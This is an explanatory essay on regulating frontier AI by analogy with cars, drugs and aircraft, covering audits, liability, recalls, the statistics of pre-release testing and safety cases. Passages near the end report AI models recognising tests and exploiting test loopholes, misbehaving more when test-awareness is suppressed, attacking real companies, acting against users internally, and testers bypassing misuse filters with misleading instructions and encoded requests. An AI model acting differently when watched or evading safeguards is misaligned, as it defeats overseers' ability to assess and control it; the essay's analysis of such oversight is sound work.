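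Anthropic (2026) published the proposal in June as its *Advanced AI Framework*. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a report on these risks at least every six months.

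Within six months of enactment, each developer would also have to begin regular reviews by at least one independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the full risk report, use the developer's most capable models and question its staff. It would then publish a review, including any disagreement about the level of risk. The evaluator would have to keep trade secrets confidential but could otherwise criticise the developer freely.

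Anthropic offers policymakers several options for what happens next. In the main one, a government agency reads the reports and looks for any of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found that the models, as released, pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards.

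If the agency finds a violation, it can seek fines or block the release of further models until the developer corrects the problem. In extreme cases it can restrict models already in use.

The FAA can refuse to certify an aircraft it finds unsafe, even if the design meets every written rule. Under Anthropic's main option, by contrast, a developer does not need the agency's permission to release a model. If an evaluator with proper access found the risk acceptable and the agency's scientists disagreed, their disagreement would not be one of the four violations. An optional safeguard would explicitly bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk.

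If a competent evaluator with full access still could not tell whether a model was dangerous, none of the four violations would clearly apply. Under the 1938 drug law, by contrast, a similar lack of evidence was enough to keep a drug off the market.

There are good reasons to limit the agency's discretion. Officials could use a broad power to favour one company over another, and a new agency might judge the risks badly. The framework's other optional safeguards include equal treatment of equally capable models and quick review by the courts. But Anthropic would be one of the companies the agency oversees, so it has an interest in keeping the agency's powers narrow. The framework also urges the government to build the capacity to evaluate models itself, which leaves room for a stronger public role later.

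### Who chooses the examiner

The evaluator matters more when the agency can decide less for itself. Anthropic recognises that developers may look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes making neutral assignment of auditors the normal procedure. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, help fund them through fees from companies that opt in, and assign them to companies. Auditors would then have less reason to please developers. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, gives this idea some support.

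The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent and less able to use their expertise, so Congress should have the agencies oversee private auditors instead of doing all the work themselves. But the clearinghouse would also be under direct government oversight, so politicians could put pressure on it. Choosing auditors by lottery would reduce this danger. The opt-in fees are another weakness, because a company that expects a bad result could decline to take part unless the law or its customers required it to.

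### The shortage of standards and examiners

Unlike aircraft engineers, AI auditors often have no agreed figure to check a product against. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to design evaluations that measure what assessors intend, and finds little agreement on what the key risks are. Brundage and colleagues accept that no set of audit criteria is both sufficiently detailed and generally accepted. Existing laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy without specifying how strict it should be. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company had followed a weak policy, and customers might conclude that its models were safe. The Center's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people.

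Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the White House accord does not define who may conduct an assessment or what independence means, so two developers could keep the same promise with very different degrees of rigour. Her firm sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but she is right about the gap.

Qualified examiners are also scarce. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the NTIA, a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, calls for more investment in training them. Many of the best-qualified people hold shares in the companies they would examine. Small audit firms may also refuse to examine the most dangerous systems because a lawsuit could bankrupt them.

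Stricter rules can be delayed when there are too few examiners to apply them, as happened with medical devices in the EU. The 2017 regulation required every notified body to get a new designation and thousands of existing devices to get new certificates, but the examiners could not finish the work in time. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others, so many devices could stay on sale under certificates from the older, weaker system.

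Supporters of AI audits reply that the supply of examiners will grow if governments and companies create demand. Fathom, which promotes a market in AI assurance, argues in its *Congressional Briefing* for building this capacity before a crisis makes it urgent. Brundage and colleagues suggest starting with the lower levels of assurance, having lead auditors hire specialists for particular tasks, and training academic researchers. Lead auditors could not hold shares in the company they audit, but other specialists could if they disclosed them. Brundage and colleagues would also give careful auditors some legal protection, as long as victims still had someone to sue. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund that would pay only assessors with good security and a record of testing AI systems.

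A group of AI evaluators has published a standard, AEF-1, that covers access, conflicts of interest and the auditor's freedom to choose methods. According to Desai, a professional body for accountants and an AI certification company now offer a joint examination that combines a check of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

These replies are more convincing about the supply of examiners than about standards. Governments and companies can train more examiners within a few years if they pay for it, and Illinois has left some time before its first audits. Better tests would also help auditors measure a model's dangers more accurately. But neither more examiners nor better tests would settle how much risk to third parties is acceptable. Supporters of licensed examiners generally want governments to set that limit, but governments have so far mostly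 left it to the developers.

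## Release first and recall later, as with American cars

An American carmaker needs nobody's permission to sell a new model. It declares that the car meets federal safety standards, and the government checks only after the car is on sale. People who are injured can also sue.

Supporters of this arrangement think most dangers appear only when many people use a product, often in ways its designers never imagined. An official examining a prototype cannot foresee these dangers either, and usually knows less about the product than the engineers who built it. They would rather make companies pay for the harm their products cause, which gives each company a reason to prevent that harm and lets it choose the cheapest way. This also protects third parties, because a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes can sue the manufacturer without having bought the car.

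Henry and colleagues formalize this argument in a model. If a good product brings society no benefit beyond what its maker earns, and the maker of a bad one must pay for all the damage, the maker faces the same gains and losses as society. It therefore makes the right decisions about testing, release and withdrawal without a regulator.

### Self-certification and recall

Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966, a year after Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused carmakers of neglecting safety. The first federal standards followed in February 1967. According to the *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), each standard must be practicable, meet a safety need and be stated in objective terms. For example, one standard requires a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour to stop within 70 metres.

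The maker certifies that its car meets every standard, and must use "reasonable care" in doing so. It does not have to run the government's tests, because NHTSA treats the published test procedures as binding only for its own checks. A maker may rely on computer simulations if it is confident that the car would pass. NHTSA buys some new cars from dealers and sends them to laboratories for testing. If a car fails, the maker must recall the model.

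A car can meet every standard and still be dangerous, so makers must also correct safety defects that no standard covers. Once a maker decides that such a defect exists, it has five working days to tell NHTSA. It must then notify owners and normally repair the cars for free. Since 2000, when faulty Firestone tyres caused many deadly crashes, Congress has also required makers to send NHTSA regular reports of injury claims and complaints. The agency searches these reports for patterns, opens investigations and can order a recall, though a maker can challenge the order in court. Makers start most recalls themselves. Owners never bring in roughly a quarter of recalled cars.

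In the European Union, a national authority must approve a new type of car before anyone can sell it. A laboratory designated by the authority tests the car or watches the maker test it, and the authority checks that the factory can build identical copies. These checks can catch a maker's false or mistaken declaration before the car reaches the road. But the laboratory works through a fixed list of requirements, so it may miss a danger the list doesn't cover.

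The United States has more than twice as many road deaths per person as the EU. This is weak evidence for Europe's approval system, because Americans drive more, in heavier vehicles, and wear seat belts less often. American deaths per mile have fallen by more than three-quarters since 1966, partly through the kind of learning that supporters of the American system describe. Carmakers introduced electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, in the 1990s. Researchers compared the crash records of cars with and without it, and NHTSA then required it in all new cars from the 2012 model year.

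### When liability works

The economist Steven Shavell (1983) found in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* that whether society should rely on lawsuits or safety rules depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the victims would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability works well when someone cuts down a tree next to a neighbour's garage. The person with the saw knows more about the danger than any official and can probably afford to repair a garage, and the neighbour will certainly complain about any damage. Courts also need to act only if the tree hits something, whereas inspectors would have to visit every garden. But liability is poorly suited to a chemical that causes cancer twenty years later, because victims may never learn what made them ill and the damage may exceed everything the company owns.

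Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), expresses this mathematically. Let *x* be a firm's spending on care, *p*(*x*) the resulting probability of an accident, and *h* the harm an accident would do. Society wants the firm to choose the *x* that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

If the firm has assets *y*, and victims would sue with probability *q*, the firm instead minimises

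*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*h*, *y*)

where min(*h*, *y*) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. A firm that owns less than the harm it could do, or that might escape a lawsuit, takes too little care.

Suppose a company worth $100 million runs a plant where an accident would do $1 billion of harm. A safety system costing $5 million a year would reduce the annual chance of an accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. It would prevent an average of $10 million of harm a year, so society would want the company to install it. But the company can lose only $100 million, so the system would save the company an average of $1 million a year, and the company would not buy it. If victims had only an even chance of suing successfully, the saving would fall to $500,000.

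Higher damages would not help, because the company cannot pay more than it has. Compulsory insurance might help, because an insurer that had to cover the full $1 billion could charge $10 million less for a plant with the safety system, provided it could verify that the system worked. But insurers may be unwilling to offer enough cover for the worst accidents. The United States caps the liability of nuclear power companies partly for this reason, and *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cap does not limit the harm itself.

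Lawsuits and safety rules can also work together. In Shavell's numerical example, the harm a firm could cause varies from $10,000 to $100,000, and the regulator cannot tell which firms are more dangerous. If the regulator relies on a rule alone, it should require every firm to spend $86.12 on care. The table shows what changes when victims can sue.

| Firm's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better if used alone | Best required spending if victims can also sue |
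|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

In the first two cases, the more dangerous firms spend more than the rule requires because they fear lawsuits, so the regulator can ask less of everyone. In the third case, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak to make any firm exceed the requirement.

American car law also combines federal standards with liability, since a maker that meets every standard can still lose a lawsuit. Shavell's analysis supports minimum standards wherever liability is weak, but it does not settle whether an official should check that a product meets them before it goes on sale.

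### The General Motors ignition switch

In the 2000s General Motors (GM) sold millions of small cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt, with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could switch off the engine while the car was moving. The driver then lost power steering, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

GM engineers had noticed the problem on a prototype in 2001, and they saw it again in 2004 as the Cobalt went on sale. In 2005 they considered a repair that would have added about 90 cents to the cost of each car and saved 10 to 15 cents in warranty claims. GM rejected it and told dealers to advise customers to take heavy items off their key rings. Its staff treated the stalling as an inconvenience, and many did not realise that it also disabled the airbags. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the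 part number, which made it harder for colleagues to work out why only the older cars were failing.

NHTSA missed the defect as well. In 2007 an official there proposed investigating why airbags in these cars were not inflating, citing four fatal crashes and 29 complaints, but a panel at the agency saw no clear pattern and declined.

A lawsuit finally exposed the cause. Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in a Cobalt in 2010, and her parents sued. In 2013 an engineer working for their lawyer took apart switches from different years and found that GM had changed the design. GM began its recall in February 2014 and eventually extended it to 2.6 million cars. GM's compensation fund, which was also open to pedestrians and people in other vehicles, accepted claims for 124 deaths.

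At 90 cents each, better switches for all 2.6 million cars would have cost about $2.3 million. GM paid about $595 million through the fund and another $900 million to settle a criminal case. GM therefore had an enormous financial incentive to fix the switch, but the incentive could not work while the people deciding on repairs did not understand the danger. Shavell's basic model assumes that firms know their own risks. When he drops that assumption and firms underestimate a risk, they take too little care even if they expect to pay for all the harm.

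GM's size did not guarantee payment either. It went bankrupt in 2009, and the new company that took over its business argued that it was not liable for many of the earlier claims. In 2016 an appeals court ruled against the new company on the ignition switch claims, largely because the old company had never told the cars' owners about the defect.

European-style approval would probably have missed the switch too, because the standard tests did not measure the effort needed to turn a key. But the supplier's tests had shown before the cars went on sale that the switch fell well short of GM's own specification. An outside auditor reading the company's records would have had a better chance of finding the problem than a laboratory testing the finished car.

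### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky defends early release without relying on lawsuits. He accepts that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, but argues that it is usually better to learn from errors and recover from them. He criticises "trial without error", the demand that nobody introduce a technology until they have solved the problems it might create. People learn how to avoid large mistakes by making small ones, so a society that forbids the trials never gains that knowledge.

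Caution can also create dangers. Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky* summarises one of Wildavsky's examples, in which a government bans a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, and manufacturers replace it with a less well understood one. AEI, a conservative think tank, wants AI policy to take more account of his related principle that the same object can bring both safety and danger.

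NHTSA estimates that airbags had saved more than 50,000 American lives by 2017. Early versions also killed about 290 people, many of them children, by inflating too forcefully in minor crashes. Regulators were partly responsible, because a federal test required airbags to protect an unbelted adult man. Engineers then developed gentler airbags. If the government had refused to allow any airbag that might kill someone, far more people would have died.

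But this example depends on particular conditions. Each airbag death was visible, investigators could trace its cause, and the early airbags were saving lives in the meantime. Trial and error is much less attractive when one error can do enormous damage, or when nobody can withdraw the product. It also distributes harm unfairly, because society can recover and learn from a fatal mistake, while the person killed may be a third party who never agreed to take part in the trial.

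Wildavsky favoured prevention where people can predict a danger and know how to avoid it. By that standard, he could have supported animal tests for the 1937 elixir, since its solvent was already known to be toxic.

### Waymo's driverless taxis

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, carries passengers in driverless cars in 15 American metropolitan areas. No federal agency had to approve its driving software first, though California requires a state permit.

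Waymo's safety record is the best recent evidence for releasing a product early. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo calculates its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95 percent fewer serious ones. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the injury figure covered more than 270 million driverless miles, far more than any company could practicably drive in tests before release. If regulators had insisted on perfect performance first, human drivers would have covered many of those miles and injured more people.

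But the cars had a fault that these averages did not reveal. In spring 2026, several drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. Waymo paused its freeway service in May and issued a recall in June. ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026) reports at least 13 such incidents, and WFTV's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 self-driving vehicles over a software issue* (2026) describes the recall as the company's fourth in 28 months.

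Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year. On November 5 three of its cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11 California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways. It said the problem had continued despite an earlier restriction and the company's attempts to correct it, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every state.

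Later that month Waymo issued two more recalls. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that they cover all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns cars that do not stay stopped when police direct traffic by hand. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault but was still developing a remedy.

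Waymo responded far faster than GM had. It runs the cars itself, so it can see what went wrong and update the whole fleet without waiting for owners to visit a dealer. But the June recall did not solve the problem. The people most at risk were road workers, who had not chosen to ride in a driverless car. A low average crash rate is weak evidence that these workers are safe, because the cars rarely encounter closed lanes.

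The quickest official action was also a permit restriction rather than a recall. California imposed it six days after the Burlingame incident, and Waymo must now show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to the state's freeways. To force a recall on an unwilling company, NHTSA would have had to investigate and establish a defect. California let the cars onto the road before anyone knew all their faults, but kept the power to withdraw its permission.

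### The case against an FDA for AI

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering letting companies release advanced AI models only after they had been "proven safe", like drugs. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, soon played this down. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), an essay in reply, argues that such a system would do more harm than the models.

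The essay's main objection to requiring approval before release is delay, and its example is heart drugs that reached Americans years after Europeans. A drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to develop, whereas many AI models are replaced within 10 to 15 months. Models also have so many uses that holding one back could slow medical research, cybersecurity and other work all at once. Large companies could pay the lawyers and wait for approval, but start-ups and universities could not. Requiring approval might also violate the First Amendment to the US Constitution, because models produce speech.

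Comparing 10 to 15 years with 10 to 15 months is misleading, because the drug figure includes discovery and all the trials. The FDA's own review usually takes about a year, and a review of an AI model need not copy it. Legislators could also exempt smaller developers, as Anthropic's framework does. The point about countless uses is harder to answer, since nobody can test them all.

Instead of approval, the essay recommends voluntary testing, technical standards, shared information and a rapid government response to specific threats. These measures are much weaker than the law for cars, which sets compulsory standards and lets the government order a recall.

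### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two state laws on frontier AI also let developers release models without permission. California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The main duties in both laws apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table compares the two laws with the federal law on cars.

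| | American cars | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standard | The government writes it | The developer writes and publishes its own |
| Permission to release | Not needed | Not needed |
| Government tests | NHTSA tests some cars on sale | None required |
| Reporting | Safety defects within five working days | Critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
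| Correction | NHTSA can order a recall | Fines, but no power of recall |

Under SB 53, a developer's published framework must explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The developer must follow the framework and publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Such protection might have helped at GM, where some engineers knew about the switch years before the recall.

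New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislators later dropped that ban and brought the law closer to California's. Fines under the New York law reach $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

The main weakness of these laws is that they let each AI developer set its own standard, whereas a carmaker cannot decide for itself how quickly its cars should stop. The reporting rules also have gaps. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident if it causes death or injury, so the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, which hurt nobody physically, might not have qualified.

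The published frameworks may still matter in court. Kierans and colleagues argue that even voluntary AI standards carry some legal force, because American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable rather than by what was common. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat company responsible for lost cargo because its boats had no working radio receivers to pick up storm warnings. Few tugs carried receivers, but they cost very little compared with the cargo. Similarly, if a developer published a safety procedure and then skipped it, an injured third party could use that as evidence of negligence. The victim would still have to trace the harm to the model, and the developer would need enough money to pay for it.

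## What tests before release can and cannot show

Lawsuits begin after someone has been hurt, whereas a test before release may find the danger first. Whether it does depends largely on how often the product fails. The solvent in the 1937 elixir was so poisonous that testing it on a handful of animals would have revealed the danger. Even a very large test can miss a fault that appears once in a million uses.

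### The rule of three

Suppose a product fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and testers use it *n* times without a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find how high *p* could plausibly be, statisticians usually look for the value at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

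*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If *n* trials produce no failures, testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. If a company gives a new drug to 3,000 patients and none suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If ten million people then take the drug, up to 10,000 might suffer liver failure.

The table applies the rule to three products. The aircraft figure uses the FAA's limit for catastrophic failures.

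| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free testing needed | What that would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 serious side effect per 1,000 patients | 3,000 patients | A large phase III trial |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate for American drivers in 2013 | 275 million miles | 100 cars driving day and night for 12.5 years |
| 1 catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | 3 billion flight hours | Ten aircraft flying without a break for about 34,000 years |

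The driving figures come from *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, and assume a perfect record, which no real fleet would have. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, a company would need to observe about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same 100 cars about 400 years. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles could show that a car injures people less often than human drivers do. Waymo has now covered about 270 million driverless miles, but it did so by running a taxi service rather than by testing before release.

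The rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use and that the product does not change afterwards. When either assumption fails, the true rate can be far above 3/*n*.

### Vioxx

The FDA approved Merck's painkiller Vioxx, which was gentler on the stomach than older arthritis drugs, in May 1999. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials by then with no apparent increase in heart attacks or strokes, but two later trials did show an increase.

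| Trial | Patients | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR, reported in 2000 | 8,076 with rheumatoid arthritis | Naproxen, an older painkiller | 20 heart attacks on Vioxx, 4 on naproxen |
| APPROVe, stopped in September 2004 | 2,586 who had had bowel polyps | A placebo | 46 patients with heart attacks, strokes or similar events on Vioxx, 26 on the placebo |

Merck explained the VIGOR result by suggesting that naproxen protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether this was right. APPROVe had one, and Merck withdrew Vioxx on September 30, 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it. In 2005 David Graham, a safety official at the FDA, and his colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They applied the increases in risk seen in trials to national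 prescription figures, so the estimate is rough.

The early trials missed the danger partly because heart attacks are common in older people. A doctor who sees liver failure in a healthy young patient may suspect a new drug, but a heart attack at 70 seems unremarkable. Researchers can find such a harm only by comparing patients who take the drug with patients who don't, and the difference may be small. In APPROVe, Vioxx caused about seven extra events a year for every 1,000 patients. A trial that gave the drug to 500 similar people for three months would produce about one extra event, which nobody could distinguish from chance.

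The early trials also enrolled patients who were unlikely to show this harm. Harlan Krumholz and colleagues, who had worked as consultants for people suing Merck, wrote in the *BMJ* in 2007 that the trials were small and short and recruited patients with a low risk of heart disease. The VIGOR results suggest how much the choice of patients matters. About 4 percent of the participants had a medical history that would normally call for daily aspirin to protect the heart, and they had 38 percent of the heart attacks. Once Vioxx was on sale, doctors could prescribe it to many more people like them.

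Even so, the Vioxx case is partly an argument for better tests. APPROVe had fewer patients than VIGOR, but it followed them for up to three years and compared the drug with a placebo. Merck could have run a similar trial before approval, though patients would then have waited longer for the drug.

### Testing software for a billion hours

Engineers can calculate how often a metal part will break by looking at how often similar parts have broken. But software, which does not wear out, fails when it receives an input that its programmers handled wrongly, and nobody knows in advance which inputs those are.

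In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could show that a flight-control program was reliable enough. They considered a program that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If a program just met that requirement, engineers testing ten copies at once would wait more than 114,000 years on average to see one failure.

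Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by extrapolating. They test a program until it fails, correct the error and repeat, then use a formula to predict how reliable the program will be after further corrections. Butler and Finelli applied such a formula to data from an earlier experiment. The program in that experiment failed on 98 percent of inputs after programmers removed one error, and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after they removed six. According to the formula, they would have to remove 23 errors to meet the aviation target. But each remaining error would show up less often than the last, so finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

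Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and to use the answer that at least two versions agreed on. If each version is wrong on one input in a million, and the errors are independent, two will be wrong together only about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested for independence by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

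Even if testers never saw two versions fail together, they could not safely assume that the versions fail independently. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers would have about a 92 percent chance of seeing no joint failure in 100 years of testing. Engineers who then assumed independence would estimate the joint rate at about 3 in 10 billion hours, more than 300 times too low.

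The argument applies only to extreme reliability in programs that run continuously. Butler and Finelli calculate that 16 days would be enough to test a program that receives one input a month, if each test took a tenth of a second. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) finds that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) concludes that scientific evidence can support only relatively modest claims. These findings are compatible, because a company can realistically test for one failure in 10,000 hours but not for one in a billion hours.

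### How airliners became reliable anyway

Airliners seem to achieve a failure rate of one in a billion hours, even though nobody can test for a rate that low. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, attributes this record less to tests and calculations than to manufacturers refining the same basic design for about seventy years. Regulators can therefore judge a new model largely by how its predecessors performed.

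Part of the usual explanation is redundancy, the use of spare systems such as a second channel for the rudder. Spare engines do make flying safer, but Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, argues that regulators predict the effects of redundancy imperfectly. In June 1982, for instance, a British Airways 747 lost all four engines after flying into volcanic ash near Java, though the pilots restarted them and landed. Birds can also damage more than one engine at once because they fly in flocks. Engineers test engines for bird strikes by firing dead birds into them from a cannon, but specialists still disagree about which birds to use, how many, and how fast to fire them.

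Downer argues that long service reveals weaknesses that tests before release miss. In the 1950s, two De Havilland Comets broke up because the cabin cracked around the corners of its openings, a weakness that pressure tests on the ground had not revealed. Investigators found the cause, and later designs avoided it. Such lessons remain useful only if new aircraft resemble earlier ones, so manufacturers are slow to change their designs. They waited for decades of military use before adopting electronic flight controls and composite materials, even though both promised to save fuel.

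Concorde was an exception. Its speed required new wings, alloys and landing gear, and only 14 aircraft entered service. They made about 50,000 flights in 27 years and had one fatal crash, near Paris in 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary airliners and that regulators had misjudged it. That may be right, but one crash is weak evidence. The true crash rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 9,000 flights to 1 in 2 million. Even 50,000 flights without a crash would have shown only that the rate was below about 1 in 17,000.

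A familiar design can also make people overconfident about a new part. The Boeing 737 MAX was a version of an aircraft from the 1960s, but it had new software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer notes that regulators can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for light modifications, but can never perfectly define what counts as a light modification.

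### Why AI models are harder to test

AI developers depend more on tests because they have neither a stable design nor decades of service behind them. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than it can show that the model lacks one. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Testers could establish that Astra had this ability by watching it succeed.

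If a model fails such a test, it may lack the ability being tested, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. They may also have been unlucky. If a model succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts, testers who try 100 times have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no successes, while a criminal who tries 10,000 times will almost certainly succeed.

AI models also change after release, whereas a pill contains the same molecule as the one in the trial. A developer may update a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, and customers can connect it to new tools or let it work for longer. A test of the original version may therefore reveal little about the version in use a few months later.

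Some users also try to make the model fail with jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past its safeguards. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 ordinary conversations without one dangerous answer. By the rule of three, the rate of dangerous answers in similar conversations is below 3 in 100,000. But people trying to break the safeguards will search for inputs that the test missed. Once one of them publishes a successful jailbreak, thousands of others can repeat a failure that never occurred in the test.

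The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so developers may overlook dangerous abilities before release. System cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model, also reported growing signs in 2026 that models recognise tests. Recognising a test does not prove that a model would act differently in real use. But if it does act differently, more tests of the same kind will not help, because they all measure how it behaves when tested.

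Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and reduce their pollution while the test lasted. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust during normal driving.

AI developers can make their tests more like real work, for example by using tasks that employees have actually given to a model. They can also suppress the model's internal activity associated with recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed some of this activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that its good results depended partly on noticing the test. A model can also mistake a real situation for a test, as when Claude models attacked real companies that they took for simulated ones.

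### Faults that testers found in time

Testing before release is still useful because it is good at finding common faults, which would otherwise do much of the damage. In the software experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, removing the first few errors reduced the failure rate more than a thousandfold.

Government testers have found serious faults in AI safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic gave Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, early versions of the filters meant to prevent misuse of its models. By Anthropic's account, the testers got past the filters by inserting misleading instructions and by encoding harmful requests in a form the filters did not recognise. Anthropic corrected these weaknesses before release, and it redesigned the safeguards in response to one of the attacks instead of just blocking it.

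Developers also find faults when their own employees use a model. After one of its models acted against its users' intentions during internal use, OpenAI added a monitoring system and replayed a small set of the same situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is good evidence that the safeguards worked in these situations, but weaker evidence that they would work in new ones, because OpenAI already knew what to look for.

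Test results can also delay a release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, OpenAI has held back several models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

### Staged release and monitoring

Developers can limit the harm from faults that tests miss by releasing a product to a small group first. If *n* users have had no serious failure, the rule of three implies that the developer should expect fewer than about 3*m*/*n* failures among the next *m* similar users. If each group is ten times as large as the last, that means at most about 30 failures before the developer learns of the problem. If the developer goes straight from 3,000 users to ten million, the limit rises to about 10,000.

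Starting with a small group protects later users only if harm appears, and someone notices it, before the next group begins. It took a comparison lasting years to settle whether Vioxx was dangerous. The small group that tried OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update liked it. The first users must also resemble the later ones. A company's employees, for example, are unlikely to attack its safeguards as criminals would.

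OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. EconoTimes reports that the company monitors all activity by its most capable research models and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. Stopping a model quickly limits the damage only after a person or program has recognised the problem.

Outside testers can also keep looking for flaws after release. In July 2025 the American centre found two in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

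### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice developed in Britain's nuclear industry after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. It spread to offshore oil and gas after 1988, when an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, thought following detailed rules was not enough. He recommended requiring each operator to explain how its platform could fail and why the precautions were adequate, and to get a regulator's acceptance of that explanation. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), a report that proposes the method for AI, six British industries use it.

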